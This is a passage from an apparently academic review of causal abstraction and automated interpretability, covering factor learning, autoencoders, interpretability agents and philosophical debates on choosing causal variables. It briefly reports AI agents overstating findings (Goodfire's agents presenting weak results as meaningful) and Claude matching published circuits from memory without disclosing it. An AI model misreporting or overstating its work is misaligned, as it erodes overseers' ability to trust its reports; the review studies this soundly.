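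The networks also do not fit the theory closely. Every neuron in one hidden layer feeds every neuron in the next. If we apply the uniqueness theorem to these arrows, the only solution has two factors, one for everything that passes from the first hidden layer to the second and one for everything that passes from the second to the third. Both have anchors, but neither gives any information about divisibility. The program could not return this solution, which needs 128 links, because the 20% limit allows at most 57 links with three factors. The limit is therefore a large part of why the program selected smaller groups of neurons. The input digits also influence every neuron in the first layer but are not among the 96 variables, which violates the assumption about unobserved causes.

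The researchers made several choices that the network did not determine. They supplied the number of factors, and Saulus and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes this number is correct and that they do not know what happens when it is wrong. They also used human concepts to name the factors. The program returned three unlabelled quantities, and the researchers labelled one "divisible by 2" only because someone had thought to check for it. Researchers studying a network that predicts how proteins fold might not have a list of concepts to check.

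A low score is hard to interpret for the same reason. The program may have missed the sum of the digits, or the network may use a shortcut that works only for numbers below one million. Changing a factor and observing the network's answer would help distinguish these cases, but Saulus and colleagues left such steering experiments to future work. The test therefore shows that one factor carries information about divisibility by 2, but not that we could control the network's answer through that factor or that the network combines it with divisibility by 3.

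### Features without rules

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have applied to much larger networks, also supply candidate variables without a high-level model. But a causal model needs a rule for computing each variable from the others, which sparse autoencoders do not provide. They are trained to reconstruct the activations with few active features, whether or not those features affect anything later in the network.

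In the hand-built network for the equality task, each of the four neurons in the first hidden row is active on only a quarter of the inputs, so a sparse autoencoder could return the neurons themselves as its features. One feature would mean "X1 is 1 and X2 is 0" and another would mean "X1 is 0 and X2 is 1", but neither is B1. The missing step is to notice that these two features have the same effect on the rest of the network and merge them to obtain B1, as causal feature learning would.

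The features also depend on how many the researcher allows. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* cites evidence that a concept with a single feature in a small autoencoder can split into several more specific features in a larger one. Some variants have stronger guarantees. For example, if certain assumptions hold, sparse shift autoencoders recover the directions for steering a network, except for their order and scale. Other variants learn small groups of directions instead of single ones, and have found visual concepts that typically occupy two to four dimensions.

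If a concept occupies several features, it is natural to intervene on the whole group, or block. But the same block may have different coordinates in two training runs, so we need to know whether an intervention on it means the same thing in both.

### Changes of description that preserve meaning

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* answers this for constructive abstractions, in which each high-level variable has its own block. We can re-code the values inside each block with any invertible function and then reorder the coordinates, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which block. These changes preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, and any other invertible change breaks at least one.

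The paper's example of a harmful change uses two variables, X1 and X2, that are each 0 or 1 and each form their own block. The new coordinates are

Y1 = X1 XOR X2 and Y2 = X2.

No information is lost, since X1 = Y1 XOR Y2. But setting X1 to 0, which used to mean setting one variable to a constant, now means copying the value of Y2 into Y1. Reading X1 also requires both new coordinates, so X1 and X2 no longer have separate locations.

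If we translate the interventions in this way, the new description is still an exact transformation of the old one. The three-gate model and its rival with D1 and D2 are related in the same way, because B2 = [D1 = D2]. A discovery method therefore cannot choose between these descriptions by exactness alone. Requiring separate blocks and interventions that set a whole block to a constant can rule out one of them.

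A change outside the permitted class can still be harmless in a particular case. Suppose one block contains X1 and X2, another contains X3 and X4, and the high-level variables are X1 XOR X2 and X3 XOR X4. Replacing X1 with X1 XOR X3 and X2 with X2 XOR X3 mixes the blocks, but X3 cancels out of X1 XOR X2, so both high-level variables keep their values and locations. The theorem concerns which changes are safe for every abstraction, including those that use all the information in a block.

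In a small experiment, the researchers trained 11 autoencoders on artificial data with two known concepts. They used one as a reference, and four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. To change a concept, they edited its block in the reference autoencoder and translated the edit to the other four. The edited outputs had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012 relative to the correct results, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The researchers had used labelled examples to match the blocks to the concepts, and the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the process that generated the data.

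The theorem assumes the blocks and the abstraction are given, so we cannot use it to find them, but it can help us compare the results of two searches. If the two sets of variables differ only by a re-coding inside each block, an intervention on a block has the same high-level meaning in both. If they differ as in the XOR example, they may give different accounts of the computation even though they contain the same information. The theorem does not cover the factors that Saulus and colleagues learn, because it requires separate blocks and those factors can share neurons.

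## Letting language models propose hypotheses

The factors that Saulus and colleagues learned had no names until someone compared them with a list of concepts. Language models know a great many concepts, so researchers have begun to use them to suggest what the parts of a network do. Hayes and colleagues had a language model write programs that imitate attention heads, and a separate procedure scored the programs. An interpretability agent also chooses and runs the experiments, usually as follows:

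1. It runs the network on some inputs and observes one component, such as an attention head.
2. It proposes one or more explanations of what the component does.
3. It designs an intervention that should have a different result if an explanation is wrong.
4. It writes and runs the code, then reads the results.
5. It revises the explanation, or accepts it and moves on to the next component.

People still choose the task and the network. In most systems they also supply the circuit, the first prompts and the tools, and they limit the number of rounds.

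The explanations are usually sentences, such as "this head copies the recipient's name". To measure IIA, we would also need to know which values the variable can take, which value it has on each input, and what the network should answer after each swap. Agents rarely specify all of this. The language model that proposed the explanation usually also decides whether the results support it.

### Agents on published circuits

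In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits, with 8 to 64 components each, that other researchers had explained by hand. One of the tasks these circuits perform is keeping track of which object is in which box. Two of the circuits perform indirect object identification, the task with Juana, Kristi and the mango.

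The agent received 20 prompts, the list of components and four tools. The tools show which tokens a head attends to, perform interchange interventions, decode intermediate activations into next-token predictions (the logit lens), and list the position of each token. In each round, the agent wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them, often with new prompts. One head seemed to track who receives a gift, so the agent replaced the two people with a company and a client to test whether the head worked only for people.

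The agent made 6,382 tool calls across all runs, or about 14 per component analysis. GPT-5 then tried to match each explanation to the right description in the original paper. The agent did fairly well, but so did a one-shot system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. Haklay and colleagues point out that the scores don't reflect the agent's better research process, which included testing explanations on new kinds of prompt. But the experiment also gives no evidence that this process led to better explanations.

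The published descriptions are an imperfect standard for grading the agent. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When the agent could not confirm this, the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that its highest attention went to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This is probably well above chance, so the label has some basis, but an agent that described the head more accurately could score lower for it.

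A correct match can also come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for indirect object identification without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their published roles. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. For the task with boxes, Claude did not say that it knew the published findings, but it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one. Researchers have explained only a few kinds of behaviour in this way, so a language model needs little evidence to make a good guess.

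To test whether Claude used the experimental results, the researchers mixed them with randomly shuffled results. Performance hardly changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. Memory alone cannot explain the scores, because what Claude had memorized was the same at every noise level. The results at moderate noise are harder to interpret, because Claude may have inferred the pattern from the remaining signal, or that signal may have been just enough for it to recall an account it had memorized.

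### Exchanging heads that do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't require a published explanation. The agent explains the components, then groups them by function. If two attention heads in a group really have the same function, swapping their weights should barely affect the network's predictions. Unlike an interchange intervention, which replaces activations, this swap changes the network's weights.

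Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers exchange each set separately and define

distance(a, b) = ½ (change after exchanging the first set + change after exchanging the second set),

where the change is the average difference between the network's original and new predictions on 40 prompts. Suppose a head's average distance is w from the other heads in its group and n from the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is (n − w) / max(n, w), which is positive if the head is closer to its own group. The table shows the average over all heads.

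| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average run | One-shot, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but mostly worse than the human researchers. Individual runs varied widely. For acronyms, the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the published groups.

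The measure tests only the groups, so an agent that groups the right heads is not penalised for describing them wrongly. It also cannot distinguish a grouping the agent remembered from one it worked out. Two heads that hardly affect the output would count as similar even if their functions differ. Two heads with the same function could appear different if they are in distant layers that represent the same information differently.

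### Training networks to have a known structure

Researchers can train networks to contain a chosen structure and test agents on those, so that the answers aren't already published. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces the method for this, interchange intervention training. This training uses the same labels as DAS, but fixes the variable's location in advance and changes the network's weights until the network's outputs match the labels. If the loss falls to zero for all pairs of inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

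One example is a network that computes "x1 and x2" with two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2

h2 = 0.05 x1 + 0.50 x2

The output is True if h1 + h2 is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose we want h1 to store x1 and h2 to store x2. If the base is x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and the source is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, copying h1 from the source gives 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the network outputs False. The causal model outputs True, because both of its variables are now True. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. A single training update raised it to 100%.

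Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) noted in *InterpBench* that this method changes only the parts of the network that the researcher has paired with a variable, so the other parts can still influence the answer. Their stricter version also swaps activations in the unpaired parts and penalises any effect on the output. They used it to train small transformers to follow programs written in RASP, the language Huang and colleagues translated trained transformers into. They continued training until every swap in the validation data had the required result.

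### HYVE and its benchmark

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, turned 84 of these networks into a benchmark for agents. They traced each of the 163 components to a variable in the original program and wrote a short description of its role. They also gave each component one of five tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects whether a condition holds.

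Their agent, HYVE, receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, but not the program or a description of the task. For each component, it writes code to observe the component and separate code to test its hypothesis. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HYVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. It receives the list of tags only after analysing every component.

The researchers ran HYVE with four language models. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower of the two grades counted. In the table, a perfect description score is 1.

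| Model | Correct tags | Description score | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

An agent that always chose the most common tag would be right 44% of the time. An agent could also work out many of the tasks from the examples without looking inside the network. The description scores are therefore the best evidence of what the agents understood about the mechanism, and none is above 0.59.

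The researchers examined 17 components by hand to see where the process failed. The hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini almost always followed from what they had observed, but their tests were weaker. In one case, an agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It tested this by disturbing the component and checking whether performance dropped, but performance could drop whether or not the component combines anything. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were less informative.

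When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the description scores fell by at most 0.07, so most of what HYVE got right was already in its first hypothesis. They still consider testing necessary, because an untested description may be right by luck. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing any steps. It intervened on the network in only 15 of them, and in four it never loaded the network. It still described the tasks correctly as often as HYVE did with the same language model.

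The last experiment used a ten-component circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Some of the components appear to hold the answer but have little effect when changed. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini, which had the highest description score on the benchmark, had only one correct. It often described a component as causing the answer because the component's activations pointed to the answer, which is the same mistake as inferring causation from a probe. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that success on the benchmark may not carry over to ordinary networks.

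Unlike in ordinary networks, every component in the benchmark's networks has a definite role that was specified before training. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the InterpBench programs that define these roles, and another 59 came from TracrBench, a collection also generated with language models. An agent that recovers such a program has found a familiar operation in a network it hasn't seen before, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would find an operation that has no name.

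### Finding features as well as explaining them

HYVE needs a circuit to start from. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) looks for features as well as explaining them. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, one agent compares the network's activations on Spanish prompts and other prompts, and keeps the features whose activations differ most. A second agent writes prompts that should activate a feature and similar ones that should not, then revises its explanation of the feature when the results contradict it. For one feature, the first explanation was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The revised explanations all added that the feature responds to informal French.

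For each feature, the researchers ranked the first explanation against up to four revised ones on seven measures. A revised explanation came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence that revision helps, because if the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time.

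The system also found neurons for Python syntax that other researchers had identified by hand, which shows that the search can work. But it needs prompts that someone has already sorted into groups, such as Spanish and not Spanish, and it would miss a variable that matches none of those groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave discovery without such labels to future work.

Another way to find candidates is to start from an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to other features and to the answer on a particular prompt. Such a graph can contain hundreds of features, so researchers merge similar ones into groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) measures which words in the prompt activate each neuron and which answers the neuron promotes, groups neurons by these measurements, and then uses a language model to name the groups. The grouping step is close to causal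 feature learning, although the researchers still choose the number of groups. For eight groups in a circuit that recalls state capitals, they tested how well each name predicted the group's effect on the answer. The average correlation was 0.81 for the language model's names and 0.65 for names written by people.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) instead let a language model group the features by their short descriptions. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it produced a group for the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 of 100 cases. On arithmetic, its groups were too coarse to show the structure researchers had already found. This weakness is to be expected, because features with similar descriptions can have different roles in a calculation.

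### Descriptions learned from activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that describes activations in text without requiring a candidate variable or sorted prompts. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

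The descriptions can suggest hypotheses that researchers had not considered. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had concluded from misleading cues that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original languages.

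They also tested some descriptions by intervention. When the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead. They reconstructed an activation from both the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

The reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable or meaningful, and without preparation the first copy produced nonsense. The researchers trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the first copy for departing too far from what it had learned. The network's activations determine much of the content of the descriptions, but the vocabulary comes from human language. The descriptions contain invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check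 them by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an accurate reconstruction does not show that the description is a good explanation, because the text only has to identify the activation. For example, a description that mentions Dallas might allow the second copy to reconstruct an activation that also represents Texas, because that copy has learned that Dallas is in Texas. The description would then omit Texas, the step we want to find.

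The descriptions can still contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked the language model Qwen3-8B about hidden attributes of texts, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. However, the researchers chose the attributes, so the test covered only concepts they already had in mind.

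### Do language models widen the candidate space?

One argument for using language models is that their knowledge covers more fields than any researcher's. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the AI company Goodfire, gives the example of a genomics model that behaved differently on the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning specialist might see nothing special in these, but an agent can recognise them as the three stop codons, which mark where a protein ends.

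Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to increase this breadth in *Mechanist*. Their agent draws on a graph of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields. When they removed the graph, the agent's hypotheses became less varied. They converted each hypothesis into a vector and measured variety as the average distance from the centre. The result shows that the graph helped the agent cover more topics, but not that its hypotheses were true or new. A language model also rated their novelty, but it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote them.

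In one case study, the agent investigated how language models separate facts from other people's beliefs. If a prompt states that James wrongly believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may misstate where the final is or what James believes. The agent proposed that two computations interfere with each other. In Pythia-1B, disabling one attention head reduced accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%. Disabling three others reduced accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%. The claim about these heads was new, but psychologists already describe similar interference in people.

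The opposing argument is that language models draw on the same concepts and literature as the researchers. Claude's guess about the task with boxes supports this, since it came close to the published algorithm without any experiments. Both arguments can be right, because a language model can suggest many candidates that a particular researcher would not list and still leave out every variable that nobody has described. Its suggestions may be enough to recognise stop codons, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may use variables that do not match any concept in biology.

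None of these studies clearly shows an agent proposing such a variable. The proposal would probably be a rule without a familiar name. In the equality task, for example, a variable could follow any of 65,536 rules, few of which have a short description in English. An agent could still write any of them as a table or a program, which is precise enough for interchange interventions. For a protein network, an agent might propose a rule that sorts sequences in a way that matches no known chemical property. The closest familiar property might predict the results of most swaps correctly, so the useful tests would be those where the rule and the property predict different results.

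Researchers would also need to check whether the proposed rule came from the network. They could ask the same language model for hypotheses without giving it access to the network, or give it shuffled results, as Haklay and colleagues did. If it still proposed the same rule, the rule did not come from the experiments. The network would be the likely source if the language model proposed the rule only with the real results and the swaps favoured that rule over familiar alternatives.

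Such a proposal would depend heavily on good tests, because people could not judge it by whether it sounds plausible. Goodfire reports that its agents tend to be too optimistic. They have presented weak results as meaningful and mistaken bugs for breakthroughs, and checking their work has become the main bottleneck. Tan (2025) likewise argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the difficulty has moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their reports. Tan's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings generalise.

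## Whether search only relocates the modeller's choices

Researchers can use a search instead of proposing a causal model themselves, but someone still has to design the search. Saulus and colleagues did not design theirs to look for divisibility by 2 or 3, but the groups of neurons it found depended heavily on their 20% limit on links. A sceptic could conclude that the researchers' choices still shaped the result, through the limit rather than through a proposed model.

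### The relocation argument

The sceptic's argument applies to every method in the last four sections:

1. The variables that a search returns depend on the network, but also on the candidate space, the permitted alignment maps, the interventions and the score.
2. People choose the last four.
3. Other reasonable choices would give different variables for the same network.
4. Nothing in the network shows which choices are right.
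5. Therefore, the variables that a search returns depend on choices that the network does not justify.

Earlier sections give several examples of the third premise. Sutter and colleagues could align an algorithm with untrained language models once they replaced rotations with a more flexible map. Causal feature learning recovers B1 when the equality task has three shapes but not when it has two.

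Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that because a causal model makes predictions about interventions, someone also has to decide which actions in the world count as which interventions. For example, an intervention on a medical treatment should presumably change who gets the treatment without changing how the treatment works. In a network, a researcher has to decide whether replacing two neurons counts as an intervention on one high-level variable or several. The test becomes circular if the researcher counts a replacement as an intervention on a variable only when the output changes as the model predicts, because then no replacement can refute the model.

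The conclusion in step 5 is hard to deny. But the claim that search *only* relocates the modeller's choices is stronger, because it implies that those choices had already determined the result. The table shows what each route leaves undecided.

| Route | What people supply | What comes from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a posited model | The variables, their rules, where to look and how to read the values | Whether swaps have the predicted effects |
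| Distributed alignment search | The variables, their rules, the type of map and usually the layer and number of dimensions | The subspace, and how well the variable fits there |
| Searching candidate models | A list of models or a language for writing them, the type of map and the score | Which candidates fail, and where the best one fits |
| Causal feature learning | The low-level variables, which of them are causes and which are effects, and the interventions | Which states have the same effects, and so the values of the new variable |
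| Low-rank factors | The number of factors, the limit on links, the anchor requirement and, afterwards, the names | Which neurons each factor connects, and the rules between them |
| Language-model agents | The task, the tools, usually the circuit, and the human writing that trained the agent | The results of the experiments, to the extent that the agent uses them |

The choices in the lower rows are mostly more general, though not always fewer. The three-gate model applies only to a task about pairs of matching objects, but a researcher who knows nothing about proteins could require anchors in a network that predicts how proteins fold.

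### Green, grue and the choice of variables

Nelson Goodman published a version of this problem in 1955. An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second hypothesis implies that every emerald not examined before that date is blue.

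Grue seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date. Green would seem artificial to a community that grew up with the words *grue* and *bleen*, where bleen is the same idea with the colours exchanged, because its members would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

Asking what would have happened if nobody had examined this emerald doesn't break the tie by itself. We would say that it would still have been green, but Warren (2021) describes how a defender of grue can answer that it would still have been grue, and therefore not green. To reject this answer, we need some other reason to think that the emerald's colour, rather than its "grulour", would have stayed the same.

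Causal variables have the same symmetry. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles at positions P1 and P2 that do not affect each other. We can describe the same system with

C = 2 P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2 P2.

These equations lose no information, since we can solve them for P1 and P2. If P1 = 2 and P2 = 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so intervening on one variable in the original description means intervening on both in the new one. The reverse is also true. Reducing C to 4 while keeping D at 8 moves the particles to 0 and 4.

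For particles, we have a reason to prefer P1 and P2, because they describe separate places and nobody could reliably change C alone without coordinating what happens in both. Spirtes accepts this but doubts that it helps elsewhere, because a person's IQ and personality, or a country's GDP and inflation, do not occupy separate places. Variables that a network spreads over the same layer of neurons do not occupy separate places either.

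Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, finds that the symmetry in Spirtes's simple example extends to linear models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Eberhardt then examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between the descriptions.

Perhaps two such descriptions do not disagree. *Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers, 2020) proposes that models with different variables are equivalent if they agree on all the essential causal information that their shared variables can express. By this standard, the three-gate model and the rival with D1 and D2 would differ if B1 and D1 were the same variable, because B1 affects the answer and D1 does not. But although B1 and D1 always have the same value on ordinary inputs, an intervention on one is not simply an intervention on the other.

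### What the data can settle

The symmetry is incomplete because some descriptions fit a system better than others. If the particles' positions are independent and vary equally, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Researchers usually assume that causally unconnected variables are independent, so this correlation counts against describing the system with C and D.

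How far the assumption narrows the choice of variables depends on the data. Spirtes notes that for linear systems with normally distributed variables, infinitely many descriptions satisfy it. For instance, the sum and difference of P1 and P2 are also independent. If each position is instead either 1 or −1, a sum of 2 means the difference must be 0, so the sum and difference are no longer independent. Casini et al. (2021) use independent components of this kind to detect badly defined variables, such as total cholesterol, from data.

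We can try the same test on the equality task. With three shapes chosen at random, B1 and B2 are independent, but D1 and D2 are not, since the answer is True with probability 1/3 when the first pair matches and 2/3 when it doesn't. The test therefore favours the three-gate model. With two shapes, all of these probabilities are 1/2 and the test cannot distinguish the models. A researcher could also choose inputs that make D1 and D2 independent and B1 and B2 dependent. The variables selected under the assumption would then depend on the researcher's choice of data.

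Another of Spirtes's examples gives the system a larger role in the choice of variables. Suppose a model has a variable for whether two things match, but no variables for the things themselves. We can make them differ by changing either one, and the model doesn't specify which to change. The same ambiguity makes total cholesterol a bad variable, but it does no harm in the hand-built network, because changing either X1 or X2 so that they differ makes p = 1, and the rest of the network computes the same answer. An experiment can show whether a variable has this kind of ambiguity, so the difference between total cholesterol and B1 is more than a difference in wording.

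### Simplicity depends on the language

If several models pass the same tests, we could choose the simplest. A common measure of simplicity is description length, the number of symbols or operations needed to write a model down. But this length depends on the language we use to write the model.

Suppose our language has one operation, which tests whether two things are equal. The three-gate model uses it three times. The rival uses it four times, once for D1 and three times for D2. Now suppose the only operation is

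Q(a, b, c, d) = [[a = b] = [c = d]],

which solves the whole equality task in one step. We can still test whether a and b match by writing Q(a, b, 0, 0). The three-gate model again needs three operations, but the rival needs only two, because D2 is a single use of Q. Each model is the simpler one in one of the languages.

The choice of language has a limited effect. If translating between two languages never adds more than c symbols, a model that is shorter by more than 2c in one language is also shorter in the other. High-level models are usually too small to differ by that much, so the choice of language can change which one is shorter. Here the models differ by one operation, while defining Q takes three equality tests.

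Choosing the variables is partly a choice of language, as *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out. The paper adds that if the variables are well chosen and we understand how the system behaves, it should at least be clear which equations connect them. Searching for short equations after fixing the variables therefore leaves out much of the problem.

The number of arrows between variables depends less on the language used to write the rules. The three-gate model has six and the rival has seven, whichever operations we use. In an example from Spirtes, A causes B, but rewriting the system in terms of mixtures of A and B gives two variables that affect each other. If we prefer few arrows and no cycles, we would choose A and B here, but we would choose the mixtures in a system where the mixtures had the simple relationship. The researcher chooses this standard, but the system determines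 which variables meet it. Counting arrows doesn't distinguish simple rules from complex ones with the same number of inputs, since a rule with four inputs adds four arrows whether it is a single comparison or a huge table.

We can also look for a language that suits the network. The length of a RASP program, for example, gives some indication of how much work a transformer would need to do to run it. Geiger and colleagues give a broader reason to trust simplicity, citing evidence that people and neural networks both learn in ways that resemble compression, so algorithms we can describe briefly may resemble the ones networks learn. Preferring simple algorithms then rests on a hypothesis about training, which could fail for a network that has memorised its answers.

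### Counting what the tests contribute

Whether search *only* relocates choices is partly a question of quantity. Suppose we start with N equally plausible candidates and our tests leave k of them. The tests have then supplied

log₂(N / k) bits,

where each bit halves the number of possibilities. If 32 of 1,024 candidates survive, the tests have supplied log₂(32) = 5 bits. Choosing one model out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the other 5 have to come from somewhere else, such as a preference for simple models.

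We can make the same count for the hand-built network. With objects coded as 0 or 1, there are about 2.1 billion pairs of true-or-false variables, so choosing one pair takes 31 bits. We say a pair passes if we can align its variables with separate groups of neurons in the first hidden row, the output depends only on those two variables, and every swap has the predicted effect.

| Candidate space | Pairs | Pairs that pass | Bits from the tests | Bits from elsewhere |
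|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| Any two comparisons between two objects | 15 | 1 | 3.9 | 27.1 |
| Any two true-or-false variables | 2.1 billion | 4 | 29 | 2 |

In the middle row, someone has guessed that the network compares objects two at a time. There are six such comparisons and 15 ways to choose two of them. Three of these pairs of comparisons fit the network's ordinary answers, because they all give the same answers when the objects can only be 0 or 1. One of the three compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. Interventions leave only one pair, since the hidden row does not record whether A1 and A3 match. The initial guess still ruled out most of the alternatives, so a sceptic who says that search only relocates the modeller's choices would be nearly right about this search.

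In the last row, by contrast, the tests supply 29 of the 31 bits, and the other 2 only determine whether each variable is True for a match or for a mismatch. The larger candidate space gave the tests on the network more candidates to rule out. For most networks, such a search would be too large to run.

These numbers are an illustration, not a measure of how good a method is. A single posited model gets 0 bits for passing, even though it could have failed. We can also inflate the score by adding 1,024 absurd candidates to the original 1,024. If the added candidates all fail, the tests supply 6 bits instead of 5, but we have learned nothing more.

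The formula also assumes that every candidate was equally plausible at the start. If not, we should replace it with −log₂(p), where p is the total probability that the survivors had before the tests. Eliminating the other 992 candidates supplies only about 0.15 bits if the 32 survivors started with 90% of the probability, and about 6.6 bits if they started with 1%. Even this version is too simple, because it treats each model as either eliminated or not, and in practice an IIA of 85% doesn't settle which.

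Finally, the count depends on choices outside the list of candidates. If we allowed the more complicated swaps that translate the rival into the three-gate model, at least 12 pairs would pass instead of 4, and the tests would supply at most 27.4 bits. We also can't learn from the count whether the list contained a good description of the network. If a network used a variable with five values, a search through pairs of true-or-false variables could eliminate billions of candidates without finding it.

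### Choosing a class that could have failed

All inquiry starts with hypotheses, and experiments still require assumptions. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, argues that even randomised trials cannot establish causal structure on their own, and gives an example of two causal structures that remain indistinguishable after every possible experiment. We still make discoveries through clinical trials, which depend on assumptions, so a method's dependence on assumptions does not show that it discovers nothing.

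Choosing a class of models is different from choosing an answer if the class might contain nothing that fits. Huang and colleagues searched for short RASP programs and found none for the networks that failed to generalise to longer inputs. Their choice of language did not guarantee that they would find a program. But Sutter and colleagues proved that allowing any invertible map all but guarantees a fit, so finding one is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

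A climate study shows how a result can depend on the researchers' choices without being contained in them. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) gave their program detailed measurements of wind and sea-surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific, but no record of past El Niño events, the periods when that part of the ocean is unusually warm. The program grouped the temperature patterns by their relation to the wind patterns, and El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, emerged as separate groups. Grouping the temperatures alone did not find El Niño, nor did grouping the temperatures and winds together.

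Choosing the right ocean and the right two quantities helped the researchers a great deal. Their choice to group states by their relation to something else also mattered, as the failure of the other two methods shows. But they could have applied that general principle to brain recordings or share prices. It does not specify warm water, which came from the data.

General assumptions are weaker than specific models because they allow more possible results. They can still have large effects, as the 20% limit did in the divisibility test. That limit has nothing to do with arithmetic, so Saulus and colleagues did not build in divisibility by 2 by choosing it. But we don't know that 20% was right for those networks, and another limit might have produced different factors. Their result therefore depends partly on the networks and partly on their assumptions.

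### Variables that depend on a purpose

The sceptic also assumes that only the network could justify a choice of variables, but some choices may properly depend on what we want to do.

The philosopher James Woodward defends this view for science in general. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) summarises his account, in which variables are means to an end, and the end Woodward considers is causal explanation. He therefore recommends variables that have unambiguous effects, that we can change independently of one another, and whose causal relationships hold in a range of conditions. Whether a variable serves the end people have chosen does not depend on their preferences. For example, total cholesterol has ambiguous effects on the heart even if a doctor would like to use it as a variable.

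Rice objects that scientists have many aims besides causal explanation, and that the available data and mathematical techniques limit their choices whatever the aim. We should therefore call a set of variables the best of those available, rather than simply the best. This applies well to interpretability, where researchers usually use linear maps to look for variables, partly because we know how to train such maps. The variables they find are the best of those that can be found with linear maps.

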